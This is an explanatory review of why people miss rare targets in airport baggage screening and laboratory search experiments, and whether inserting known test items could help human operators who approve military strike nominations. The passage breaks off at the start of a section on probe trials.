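# Missed Rare Targets, Inserted Test Items and the Approval of Weapon Strikes

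## Rare targets, inserted tests and weapon approval: the background

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Psychologists study it in the laboratory, and it is relevant to any job where someone checks a long series of cases that are nearly all harmless. The best-known example is airport security. Many airports try to counter the effect with threat image projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Approving military strikes may be another such job. If so, inserting test proposals that operators should refuse might show how carefully they check and help them check better.

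An airport screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decides within seconds whether to let each bag through or send it for further search. European rules limit each session at the screen to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a break or changes task. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed screeners at an international airport and found that those who kept to the limit inspected about 120 images a session. A few such sessions a day add up to several hundred bags.

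Hardly any of those bags hold a weapon. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for checkpoints in the United States, counted 6,678 firearms there in 2024, or 7.4 for every million people screened (TSA, 2025). TSA's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) reports more than 2 billion carry-on items for the same year, or roughly one firearm in 300,000 items. At 500 bags a day, a screener would wait about 600 working days to come across one. These figures include only the firearms that screeners found, and nobody has a count of the ones they missed.

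A military operator may have to review a queue of strike nominations, each of which proposes a person, an object or a place for attack and needs a human decision. An analyst or a software program may have prepared the nomination. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes programs that generate such recommendations as already operational. Suppose that nearly all the nominations are sound and that the operator approves nearly all of them. The operator's job is to catch the few that are invalid, for example because the building is a school, or because the intelligence is a month old and the people it concerned have moved out.

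In both jobs, one answer is right nearly every time, the worker gives it nearly every time, and the rare case calls for the other one. "Clear" at the airport corresponds to "approve" in the queue, even though the first means "no, nothing here" and the second means "yes, go ahead". "Stop this bag" corresponds to "refuse", and the knife corresponds to whatever makes the nomination invalid.

Baggage screening is only partly comparable to strike approval. A knife is visible in the X-ray image, but the fact that makes a nomination invalid may not be in the file, in which case even a careful reviewer will not find it there. Mistakes also have different consequences. Stopping a harmless bag delays a passenger by a few minutes, whereas refusing a valid nomination may let an armed enemy get away, and approving an invalid one may kill people whom nobody meant to attack. Evidence from baggage screening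 can therefore suggest what happens in strike approval, but someone would still have to check.

### Two meanings of "target"

Psychologists use "target" for whatever the searcher is looking for, such as a knife. Armed forces use it for what they may attack, though even allies define it differently. A United States reservation in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine on targeting, gives both the NATO and the American definitions. NATO's covers any area, structure, object or person against which forces can use a capability, lethal or not, to produce an effect. The American definition is narrower and covers only an entity or object that performs a function for the threat.

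In an approval queue, "target" can mean opposite things to a psychologist and an officer. The operator needs to detect nominations that nobody should attack, so a psychologist would call a wrongly nominated school "the target", while an officer would take the word to mean something to attack. Here, "search target" means the thing a searcher is looking for, such as a knife in a bag, and never something to attack. Something an officer would call a target is a "strike nomination" while it awaits a decision, and an "invalid nomination" if the right decision is to refuse it. "Prevalence" is the share of cases in which the thing to detect is present, such as the share of bags that hold a search target or the share of nominations that are invalid.

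### Hits, misses, sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way of scoring yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. It starts by sorting every decision into one of four outcomes. The invented counts below describe a screener who inspects 1,000 bags, 20 of which hold a search target, and an operator who decides on 1,000 nominations, 20 of which are invalid. The numbers are the same for both workers so that the rows are easy to compare.

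| Outcome | Screener | Operator | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Stops a bag that holds a search target | Refuses an invalid nomination | 14 |
| Miss | Clears a bag that holds a search target | Approves an invalid nomination | 6 |
| False alarm | Stops a harmless bag | Refuses a valid nomination | 49 |
| Correct rejection | Clears a harmless bag | Approves a valid nomination | 931 |

The screener stops 14 of the 20 bags that hold a search target, a hit rate of 70%, and misses the other six. She also stops 49 of the 980 harmless bags, a false alarm rate of 5%. The operator refuses 14 of the 20 invalid nominations and approves the other six. He also refuses 49 valid ones. The standard terms can be confusing at first when applied to nominations, because a "miss" is the approval of an invalid strike and a "correct rejection" is the approval of a valid one.

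Both workers give the right answer 945 times in 1,000, but a screener who passed every bag without looking would be right 980 times. The share of correct answers is therefore nearly useless as a score when prevalence is low. The operator's approval rate is not much better, because a perfect operator would approve 98% of this queue, only two percentage points less than one who approved everything without opening a file.

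The theory is mainly used to separate two reasons for a miss. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain the reasoning for bags. An X-ray image gives the screener some amount of evidence that a bag holds a search target. The evidence is noisy, because a hair dryer may look a bit like a gun and a knife seen end-on may barely resemble a knife. The spreads of evidence for bags with and without a target therefore overlap, though the average is higher for bags with one. The screener stops a bag when the evidence passes a certain level, called her criterion. Her sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two spreads, measured in standard deviations.

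Both quantities come out of the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 5% becomes −1.64. For the counts in the table, d′ is about 2.2 and c is about 0.56. A c of zero means no bias either way, and a positive c means the worker needs strong evidence before stopping a bag or refusing a nomination.

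Suppose a supervisor now tells the screener to be stricter, and over the next 1,000 bags she catches 17 of the 20 search targets but also stops 127 harmless bags. Her d′ is still about 2.2, so by this measure she tells knives from hair dryers as well as before, even though her hit rate has risen from 70% to 85%. Her c has dropped to 0.05 because she is stopping more bags. She finds three more search targets but makes 78 more pointless searches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a miss and of a search, which are very different for strikes than for bags.

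The same reasoning can be used to infer why a hit rate has changed, which is why Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object to judging people on detections alone. If the hit rate falls, either sensitivity has dropped or the criterion has risen. False alarms help to tell which, because they increase when sensitivity drops and decrease when the criterion rises. If there were almost none to begin with, they have no room to fall, and the two explanations become very hard to separate. An operator who almost never refuses anything would present this difficulty.

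The formula for d′ assumes that the two spreads of evidence are equally wide. Sterchi and colleagues doubt this for baggage, because some prohibited items are easy to spot and others very hard, which widens the spread for bags that contain one. They recommend always calculating a second measure, dₐ, that allows for the difference. If the spread is twice as wide for bags with a search target, the stricter screener's dₐ rises from 1.7 to 2.0 on the same invented counts. A change that appears to be entirely in her criterion under d′ therefore includes some gain in sensitivity under dₐ, so it is worth checking which measure was used for any claim that a remedy "only" moves the criterion.

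### Four causes of a wrong approval

An operator may approve a strike on a school for several different reasons, and the record of the decision will look the same in each case.

Rarity itself is one reason people miss search targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which two thresholds govern a search. The criterion is the amount of evidence a searcher needs to call something a search target. The quitting threshold is the point at which the searcher stops looking and answers that nothing is there. When search targets become rare, a person may demand more evidence, give up sooner, or both. For example, an operator who has seen 400 sound nominations in a row might look at the next satellite picture for two seconds and move on before noticing a playground in it.

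The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a watch goes on. Psychologists first studied it in people who had to monitor a display for occasional faint signals. Although the signals in those experiments were rare, the vigilance decrement is separate from the effect of rarity, which can cause misses in the first ten minutes of a shift. The decrement, by definition, takes time to build up. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a screening image stays up until the viewer moves on. A strike file would presumably stay up too. The vigilance decrement would be at work if an operator refused a nomination for a clinic at the start of the shift and approved a nearly identical one four hours later.

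Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation instead of checking it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow its advice when they should not. An operator commits a commission error if he thinks a building looks like a family home but approves the nomination because the software rates it at 95%. This can happen even when the operator is not tired. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes the effect of long watches from complacency, an uncritical reliance that develops when people work with highly reliable machines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) objects to such deference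 on moral grounds, even when the machine is right, because it interferes with the operator's duty to exercise human judgement.

Finally, someone who presses the same button hundreds of times gets fast at pressing it and may press it before deciding. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, call this a motor response bias and treat it as distinct from other sources of missed search targets. An operator might spot a school and mean to refuse the strike, but have already pressed "approve", as he did the last 60 times. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe laboratory tasks that make the same demand, in which people press a key for every digit except, say, three. They must notice the three and also hold back a movement that is already under way.

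Reflexive approval covers more than this slip of the finger. It means approving a nomination out of habit, without an examination that could have led to refusal. An operator who takes time to open the file and scroll to the bottom, but approves without having taken anything in, is also approving reflexively. In the low-prevalence effect, by contrast, the person does look but stops too soon or wants too much proof, although in practice a search that keeps getting shorter eventually stops being a search. Reflexive approval also differs from automation bias because it does not depend on a machine's advice and would continue even if every nomination came from a human colleague.

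These causes can all affect the same person in the same minute, but they are worth separating because they suggest different remedies. A rest break is an obvious remedy to try for the vigilance decrement, but it has no obvious bearing on rarity. Hiding the software's rating until the operator has formed a view is meant to reduce automation bias. An "undo" button lets an operator who responded too quickly correct the mistake, but it doesn't help one who never saw the school.

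### Seeds

A seed is a test item with a known correct answer, inserted among real cases, such as a fictional gun in the image of a real suitcase, an extra scan with a tumour in it, or, in an approval queue, a nomination that the organisers know to be invalid and that can never lead to a strike. Chen and Howe call their version "catch trials". Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe two ways airports use seeds. The first is to measure screeners' performance. Real misses mostly go unrecorded, but an airport knows about every missed seed, so it can calculate each screener's hit rate and send those who fall short for retraining. The second is to change how screeners behave, since seeds make targets less rare and give regular feedback that real threats almost never provide. These uses conflict because seeds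 that are common enough to keep a screener alert also raise the prevalence she works under. Her score therefore reflects how well she searches with seeds present, and she might do worse without them.

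## Laboratory experiments on why rare targets are missed

Psychologists knew by the 1960s that people monitoring a display miss a larger share of signals when the signals are rare. Much of the later work on searching bags and scans follows from a short paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and his colleagues showed volunteers crowded pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners inspect, and varied how many contained a search target. The volunteers missed 7% of the search targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff (2007) recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

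People miss more weapons when weapons are rarer, even when the images of the weapons are the same. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reported an illustration that Wolfe gave in a talk, using figures based on laboratory experiments. A typical volunteer misses about four of the weapons when 20 X-ray images of bags with guns and knives in them are mixed into a stack of 40, and eight or nine when the same 20 images are mixed into a stack of 1,000.

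Wolfe and his colleagues also noticed that people sped up. They proposed that a long run of correct "nothing there" answers makes people stop searching sooner and sooner, until they give up in less time than it usually takes to find a target. Researchers have argued ever since about whether this explanation is correct or complete.

### What an ideal observer would do

Missing a larger share of targets when they are rare can be reasonable. If very few bags contain knives, a knife-like shape is more likely to be something harmless, so a sensible person would want better evidence before stopping the bag. Signal detection theory gives the exact amount of evidence required by an ideal observer, an imaginary searcher who knows the odds and makes as few mistakes as possible.

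Put zero halfway between the averages of the two spreads of evidence, and suppose the spreads are equally wide. Evidence of strength x is then e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a bag with a search target as from a harmless one. Before looking, the odds that the bag holds a search target are p to 1 − p, where p is the prevalence. The ideal observer multiplies the two and stops the bag if the result is greater than one. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

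c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

For a searcher whose d′ is 2, the best c at 50% prevalence is zero, because the logarithm is zero, and she misses about 16% of search targets. At 1% prevalence the best c is ln(99)/2, or about 2.3, and she misses about 90%. The table shows what several rules would produce over 10,000 bags, 100 of which hold a search target.

| Rule, with d′ = 2 and 1% prevalence | c | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
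|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the criterion that was best at 50% | 0 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| Make misses and false alarms equally numerous | 1.47 | 68 | 68 | 136 |
| Make as few errors as possible | 2.30 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Clear every bag without looking | none | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The ideal observer makes only five fewer errors than somebody who never looks at the screen. According to Caruso and colleagues, the usual rise in misses among volunteers in experiments is from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. People therefore shift in the same direction as the ideal observer, but by much less than the formula gives for a d′ of 2.

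The second rule in the table comes from *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, in which Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012) suggested that people try to keep their numbers of misses and false alarms about equal. Following this rule requires no shift at 50% prevalence and a large shift when targets are rare, though a smaller one than the formula gives.

Neither rule describes everybody. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, ten people looked for a tool among other objects. At 50% prevalence they missed 10% of the tools and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the displays without one. At 2% prevalence the figures were 31% and 0.06%. These averages give a d′ of about 3.7 at both prevalences, but c rises from 0.59 to 1.37. Under the formula, c should rise from zero to 1.04. They therefore shifted by less than the ideal observer but ended up stricter, because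 they had started out strict. They didn't equalise their errors either. At 2% prevalence, each person on average missed about six tools and raised less than one false alarm. The estimates at 2% prevalence are rough because they depend on about six false alarms in 9,800 displays.

All of this assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which nobody believes about guns on aircraft. If a miss is K times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes:

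c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln K] / d′

At 1% prevalence, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a pointless search (K = 99), the two logarithms cancel and c returns to zero, so the searcher should again miss 16% of targets and make 1,571 pointless searches. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, she should miss about 2% and stop 56% of harmless bags. If the two mistakes are equally bad and the target is as rare as a firearm at an American checkpoint, roughly one in 300,000 items, the best c would be 6.3, and she would in effect never stop a bag. A high miss rate can therefore be called "optimal" only under a stated assumption about how bad each mistake is. An organisation that wants its screeners or operators to miss little has to accept many more false alarms, unless it can make the two kinds of case easier to tell apart.

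People adjust less to the relative importance of misses and false alarms than the formula requires. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers that it was imperative to miss nothing "dangerous", but the volunteers still set a stricter criterion than would be optimal if both errors mattered equally. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paid people for finding targets and compared equal rewards with unequal ones. Unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at detecting the rare targets, but when reward and prevalence had opposing effects, the effect of prevalence was stronger.

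### Two thresholds

The formula treats a bag as a single piece of evidence that arrives all at once, but a person searches through the contents. She looks at the hair dryer, decides that it isn't a gun, looks at the next thing, and at some point stops. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that changing the prevalence changed both the criterion and the time people took to answer that nothing was there. It did not change sensitivity or the time people took to report a target when there was one.

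Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both the quitting threshold and the identification criterion that the searcher applies to each item she looks at. They rejected models in which prevalence changes only one overall criterion, because such models do not account for the change in search time.

A strict identification criterion leads a searcher to dismiss a knife she has looked straight at, while a low quitting threshold leads her to stop before she reaches it. Hit rates and false alarm rates don't separate these misses well, because a searcher who stops early comes across fewer knives and also fewer hair dryers that look like knives. Both rates fall, which looks like a higher c even if her standard for calling something a knife hasn't changed.

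Eye tracking can separate misses in which the person never looked at the target from those in which they looked but failed to recognise it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an earlier experiment by two of the team in which search targets appeared on 10% of trials. In 76% of the misses, the person had never looked at the search target. In the rest, the person had looked at it without recognising it. If strike files resemble those displays, most misses would come from parts of the file that the operator never read, and training him to recognise a school more reliably would prevent few of them.

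How long people search before giving up seems to depend partly on how quickly they have found earlier targets. The experiments in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* used an eye tracker to insert a target into the array unnoticed, at a moment the researchers chose. When this let people find targets early, they also gave up sooner on arrays that contained no target. In one condition they stopped more than three seconds (25%) sooner than people who searched without the manipulation. People also inspected fewer items before quitting when they found targets early than when they found them later. Someone who mostly finds obvious targets could therefore learn to stop searching too soon to find difficult ones.

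### Slips of the finger

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many misses happen because the person sees the target but presses the "nothing there" key out of habit. If so, the person should notice the mistake a moment later and be able to correct it.

They tested this on 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among 3 to 18 objects such as toys, fruit and birds. Each person saw 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Each display vanished as soon as the person answered. Only half of the volunteers could press an extra key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. Nobody was told whether an answer was right.

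| Share of tools missed | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Misses made up 94% of the mistakes people corrected with the key. People without the key also appeared to notice some of their mistakes. After missing a tool at 2% prevalence, they slowed down by about 160 milliseconds compared with the display just before the miss, although nobody had told them they had missed anything. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on errors once people can correct themselves.

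That is a strong conclusion to base on ten people with a correction key. Their miss rate at 2% prevalence was still two and a half times their rate at 50%, and although the difference was not statistically significant, this does not show that there was none. The corrections removed well over half of the misses at 2% prevalence, so slips of the finger clearly caused many errors in this task.

The task may have favoured slips because the objects lay apart on a white background, people took less than three seconds on average, and a tool was probably easy to recognise once someone had looked at it. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied with an experiment that used images of luggage and also let people correct themselves. They found that people still frequently missed some types of rare targets. It appears that people often fail to notice a knife in a cluttered bag in the first place.

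Speed alone doesn't fully explain the misses either. Wolfe's group had given volunteers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and they slowed down but still missed many of the rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggested several possible explanations. For instance, people might have waited before starting to search, and so not used the extra time to look. They acknowledged that further work was needed to reconcile the findings.

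The two sides disagree less about practice than their titles suggest. Fleck and Mitroff did not expect their explanation to apply to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and they called the link to baggage screening tenuous, even though screeners take only three to five seconds. Their explanation matters most where the work is fast and the answer is nearly always the same key and takes effect at once. Whether an approval queue meets these conditions depends on its design. Slips should be rare if an operator has to open a file and type a reason, but they could be common if he approves with a single click every few seconds.

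### When nobody can quit early

A sonar operator or a guard watching video monitors a continuous display and doesn't end each search by answering that nothing is there. If people miss rare targets mainly because they stop searching early, rarity should matter much less in such a task.

Becker and colleagues tested the prediction online in 2024. In their first experiment, some people looked for a T and others for an L among 24 similar shapes. For one group the shapes stood still for six seconds at a time, and for the other they drifted across the screen continuously for 24 minutes. The search target appeared in either 40% or 10% of the six-second periods. Across both kinds of display, people found 48.4% of the search targets at 40% prevalence and 43.5% at 10%. The researchers found no sign that the drop was smaller when the shapes moved.

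The second experiment removed the reason for quitting early even from the still displays. Everyone now looked for both letters, one of which appeared in 40% of the periods and the other in 10%, so half of all periods contained a target. People detected 41.4% of the common letters and 36.8% of the rare ones, again with no detectable difference between still and moving displays.

Becker and colleagues therefore place the main cause earlier in the search. On the account they favour, the visual system first ranks everything in view by how much it stands out and how much it resembles the target. Only items above a certain level, the activation threshold, get a closer look. If rarity raises that threshold, fewer items qualify. In a still display, the person would then run out of candidates and quit sooner, so the raised threshold would cause the early quitting that others had observed. In a moving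 display, the letter would drift past without getting a closer look.

The experiments make it hard to argue that quitting early explains every miss, but they give weaker support to the alternative explanation, which relies on an activation threshold. The researchers inferred this threshold without measuring it. They had no eye tracker, and they concede that people at home may have "quit" by looking away. The effects were also small, at about five percentage points, compared with a rise of 20 points or more in the older experiments. That may be partly because targets that appear 10% of the time are not very rare.

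The second experiment also shows that people can miss a rare kind of search target even when there is usually something to find. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, by Chan and Chan (2022), reports a similar pattern in one experiment with two kinds of search target, one defined by colour and the other by orientation. People missed more orientation targets in sessions where colour targets were relatively more common.

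Data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage support the same conclusion. The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rarest may also have been harder to see. Still, the result suggests that the overall prevalence of "weapons" or "invalid nominations" is too coarse to predict what people will miss. An operator might catch outdated intelligence every week and still be poor at noticing a school, if schools appear once a year.

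### The 2026 meta-analysis

In a July 2026 meta-analysis of this literature, Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 usable comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low target prevalence (1–30%) with a higher one (40–60%). In most of the low-prevalence conditions, prevalence was between 2% and 5%.

Caruso and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the other one, so the minus sign means that people demanded more evidence when search targets were rare. By convention, a difference of 0.8 is large. The results varied a good deal between studies, and the researchers calculated that the effect in a new study would probably lie between −3.50 and −0.10. The shift should therefore go in the same direction in any particular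 task, but its size is hard to predict.

On average, rarity did not reliably reduce sensitivity, the ability to tell search targets from everything else (g = 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero). Individual studies could still show a difference in either direction.

The figures may not separate criterion from sensitivity cleanly. When a person raises no false alarms, the formulas for d′ and c break down, and the usual correction is to count half a false alarm. Caruso and colleagues did this where they calculated the measures from raw accuracy data. The corrected rate then depends on how many harmless displays the person saw. Half a false alarm is 0.5% of 100 displays but 0.05% of 980. Someone who raised no false alarms in either condition would appear to raise her c by 0.35 and her d′ by 0.7 at low prevalence, just because that condition contained more harmless displays. This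 could exaggerate a criterion shift and hide a loss of sensitivity. How much it affected the pooled result depends on how many volunteers raised no false alarms.

Small studies also tended to report larger criterion shifts than big ones, and a statistical check called Egger's test confirmed the pattern. This can happen when journals publish small studies only if their results are striking, in which case the true effect is closer to zero than −1.80. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between the studies are the likelier reason, and that unpublished results could hardly reverse so large an effect. Their point about unpublished results is convincing, but their explanation of the pattern is harder to assess because they could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. The original publications had not reported enough data for the rest.

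Across the experiments, the kind of image, a time limit and whether the searchers were professionals made no reliable difference to the size of the shift. A bigger drop in prevalence went with a bigger shift, at a fairly steady 0.054 for each percentage point. This rate cannot be extended to airports, because few experiments have gone below 1% prevalence. Going from 1% to one in 300,000 is a drop of less than one percentage point, but in the ideal-observer formula it multiplies the best criterion by almost three.

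Feedback was the other feature that mattered. The criterion shift was larger by 0.97 in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they had been right than in experiments without feedback. This result is less certain than the main one, because its confidence interval runs from −1.86 to −0.08 and it was one of only two significant results among 24 analyses, when chance alone would produce about one. Summaries at the end of a block of trials showed no such effect, but those data came from a single publication. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that varied feedback directly, which began as an attempt to explain a contradiction.

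### When rarity makes people report more

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found people doing the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect predicts. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began making blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The students for whom blue dots stayed as common did not change their judgments.

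Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, the criterion fell, so rarity led to more reports. The shift occurred even when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and even when they instructed and paid people to stay consistent. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common.

Their last study is the closest of these experiments to an approval queue. People played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This suggests that an operator who rarely sees an invalid nomination might start refusing borderline strikes that he would once have approved.

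*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues, 2021) partly explained the opposite results. Many of the search experiments had given feedback, but the dot experiments had not. The team had the same people do the dot task with and without feedback, and cut the prevalence of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback after each answer, and more dots blue if they got none. Sensitivity was largely unchanged in both cases.

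Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor their errors when they get feedback and their responses when they don't. In 100 trials at 50% prevalence, someone who misjudges 16% of dots of either kind makes eight misses and eight false alarms. At 10% prevalence, she makes one or two misses and 14 false alarms. With feedback, she notices that nearly all her errors come from saying "blue", so she says it less. Without feedback, she can notice only that she is pressing the "blue" key less and less. If she doesn't realise that blue dots have become rarer, she may suspect that she has grown too strict and compensate by saying "blue" more often.

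Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, made the comparison in a visual search task. Volunteers looked for a T among Ls at 80% and at 20% prevalence. The 106 who received feedback missed more Ts and searched for less time when Ts were rare. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but they raised more false alarms.

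But feedback doesn't fully explain why rare targets are missed. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their volunteers without a correction key had a miss rate three times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. Becker and colleagues also gave none and still found a small effect. One difference is that Fleck and Mitroff announced before every 200 displays whether tools would be common or rare, so their volunteers didn't need feedback to learn this. But Levari and colleagues also warned people about the change, and those people still broadened what they counted as blue.

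The kind of task probably matters too. A single dot in the middle of a screen is impossible to overlook, so the person only has to decide what to call it. In a crowded display she also has to find the object, and she can stop looking too soon whatever her standard for calling it a search target. The same operator might therefore refuse more of the doubtful nominations he examines closely and still approve a plain mistake on a page he didn't reach.

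Most airport screeners and strike operators would rarely learn whether an individual decision was right, so Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with feedback after every trial may overstate the low-prevalence effect in such jobs. Training with feedback could make the jobs more like the experiments, because the effect of feedback can continue after the feedback stops. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had started with feedback kept their strict criterion once it ended, and their concept never widened. An operator trained on a long series of nominations, nearly all valid, with the correct answer given after each, might therefore start work already reluctant to refuse.

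## Laboratory experiments on inserting known targets, and on other remedies

If people miss targets because targets are rare, one remedy is to plant known targets, which makes targets more common and allows immediate feedback. Psychologists have tried this in the laboratory since around 1960, first with people monitoring a long series of signals and later with people searching one picture at a time. Planting targets usually helped people find more of the real ones. It is less clear how closely the planted targets have to resemble the real ones, how much the feedback contributes, and whether a few planted targets would be enough.

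### Artificial signals

*Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that research on vigilance began with wartime radar watch. A radar operator might watch a screen for hours while almost nothing happened, and a factory inspector might see many good products for each faulty one. For both jobs, researchers proposed mixing "artificial signals" in with the real ones.

*Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes two theories of why detection falls during a watch, and they give different reasons to expect inserted targets to help. According to expectancy theory, a watcher keeps a running estimate of how often signals come. Each signal she misses lowers the estimate, which makes her less ready to report the next one, so she misses more. An artificial signal could break this cycle if she takes it for a real one, especially if someone tells her when she has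 missed it. According to arousal theory, monotony makes her less alert, so anything that adds variety should help, whether or not it resembles a signal.

There is evidence for both expectancy theory and arousal theory. People who had practised with frequent signals later detected more than people who had practised with rare ones, which fits expectancy theory. Two other results fit arousal theory better. People watching a light for changes in brightness did better with varied background sounds than with constant noise, and a short rest restores performance even though the watcher learns nothing from it about how common signals are.

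One way to compare the theories is to insert artificial signals that are either identical to the real ones or plainly different. In *Artificial "signals" as an aid to an inspection task* (1964), Wilkinson had people listen to a series of tones for an hour a day and pick out those of a slightly different length. On some days he added 40 artificial signals. Some listeners heard ones identical to the real signals, with full, partial or no feedback. Others heard longer tones, with full feedback. According to Wilkinson's abstract, people detected 90% of the real signals when the artificial ones were identical and 62% when they were different, although Reece reports the reverse. Feedback improved detection, and people raised more false alarms when artificial signals were added.

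In *Experimental analysis of artificial signal type and performance feedback delivery schedule*, Prakash (2000) had 82 students monitor a task for two hours, with real signals at 2% and artificial ones at 8%. Here too, the students detected more real signals when the artificial ones were identical to them. Feedback had a detectable effect on false alarms. When the real and artificial signals were identical, students were in effect doing a task with 10% prevalence.

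Artificial signals may help even when people don't have to respond to them. Reece had 30 students watch horizontal lines for an hour and press a button when one was slightly longer than the usual three centimetres. For ten of them, real signals came at a constant rate of four every quarter of an hour, or about 1.3% of the lines. Another ten got more real signals in the second half. The last ten got the constant rate plus a few extra-long lines that they were to ignore, three in the third quarter-hour and five in the last. Detection fell during the hour in the first group but did not fall significantly in the other two.

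The eight artificial signals in an hour made up at most about 1.6% of the lines, so this is one of the few results that bear on sparse insertion, but it is weak evidence. Each quarter-hour figure rests on only 40 real signals, four for each of ten people. Reece tested for a decline within each group, and finding a significant decline in one group but not in another does not show that the two groups differed. The extra lines were only two millimetres longer than the real signals, so people had to judge them carefully before deciding to ignore them, which may be why they helped even though they were not identical to the real signals.

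Two older studies that Reece reviews suggest that frequency matters. Budin (1965) found that a small number of dummy signals helped keep performance stable but that a large number made the decline worse. In Baker and O'Hanlon (1968), people who saw a reference display once every half-hour did no better overall than people who never saw it. They were more likely to detect the first signal after the display appeared, possibly because they had learned that the display meant a signal was coming. Seeds that arrive on a schedule could create the same problem by teaching people when to pay attention.

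Sonar operators wait for weak signals that rarely come, and usually nobody tells them how well they are doing. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection and performance feedback* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) tested adding signals to such a watch and giving feedback. In four experiments, people detected targets much faster and spent more time looking at the search display. The speed advantage generally grew as the watch went on. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators, confirmed the benefits.

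The signal detection analysis showed that people needed less evidence before they reported a target and also became better at telling targets from everything else. False alarms rose modestly, but people quickly recognised most of them as mistakes. Mackie and colleagues found that the higher signal rate alone did not account for the gain, so the feedback probably contributed to it.

Most of this research measured the vigilance decrement, so it does not show whether artificial signals also reduce the misses that rarity causes. Later experiments tested this more directly.

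### A short block of frequent targets

Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), and most of them failed. In their seventh experiment, people searched for guns and knives that rarely appeared, and got no feedback. Partway through, they completed a short block in which half of the displays contained a weapon. After each answer in this block, the picture stayed on the screen with any weapon circled in red and a message showing whether they had found or missed it. When weapons became rare again and the feedback stopped, people found more of them than they otherwise would have, but also raised more false alarms.

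The rise in false alarms suggests that the block at least partly worked by making people readier to say "weapon".

The block used different weapons from the rest of the experiment, so people did not need to see the exact gun beforehand. But the block included both guns and knives, so the experiment could not show whether practice with guns alone would have helped people find knives.

### Scattering the known targets

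A block interrupts people's real work and measures their performance only at that moment. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, therefore also tried scattering displays with known targets among the real ones. They called these displays "probes", which are a kind of seed.

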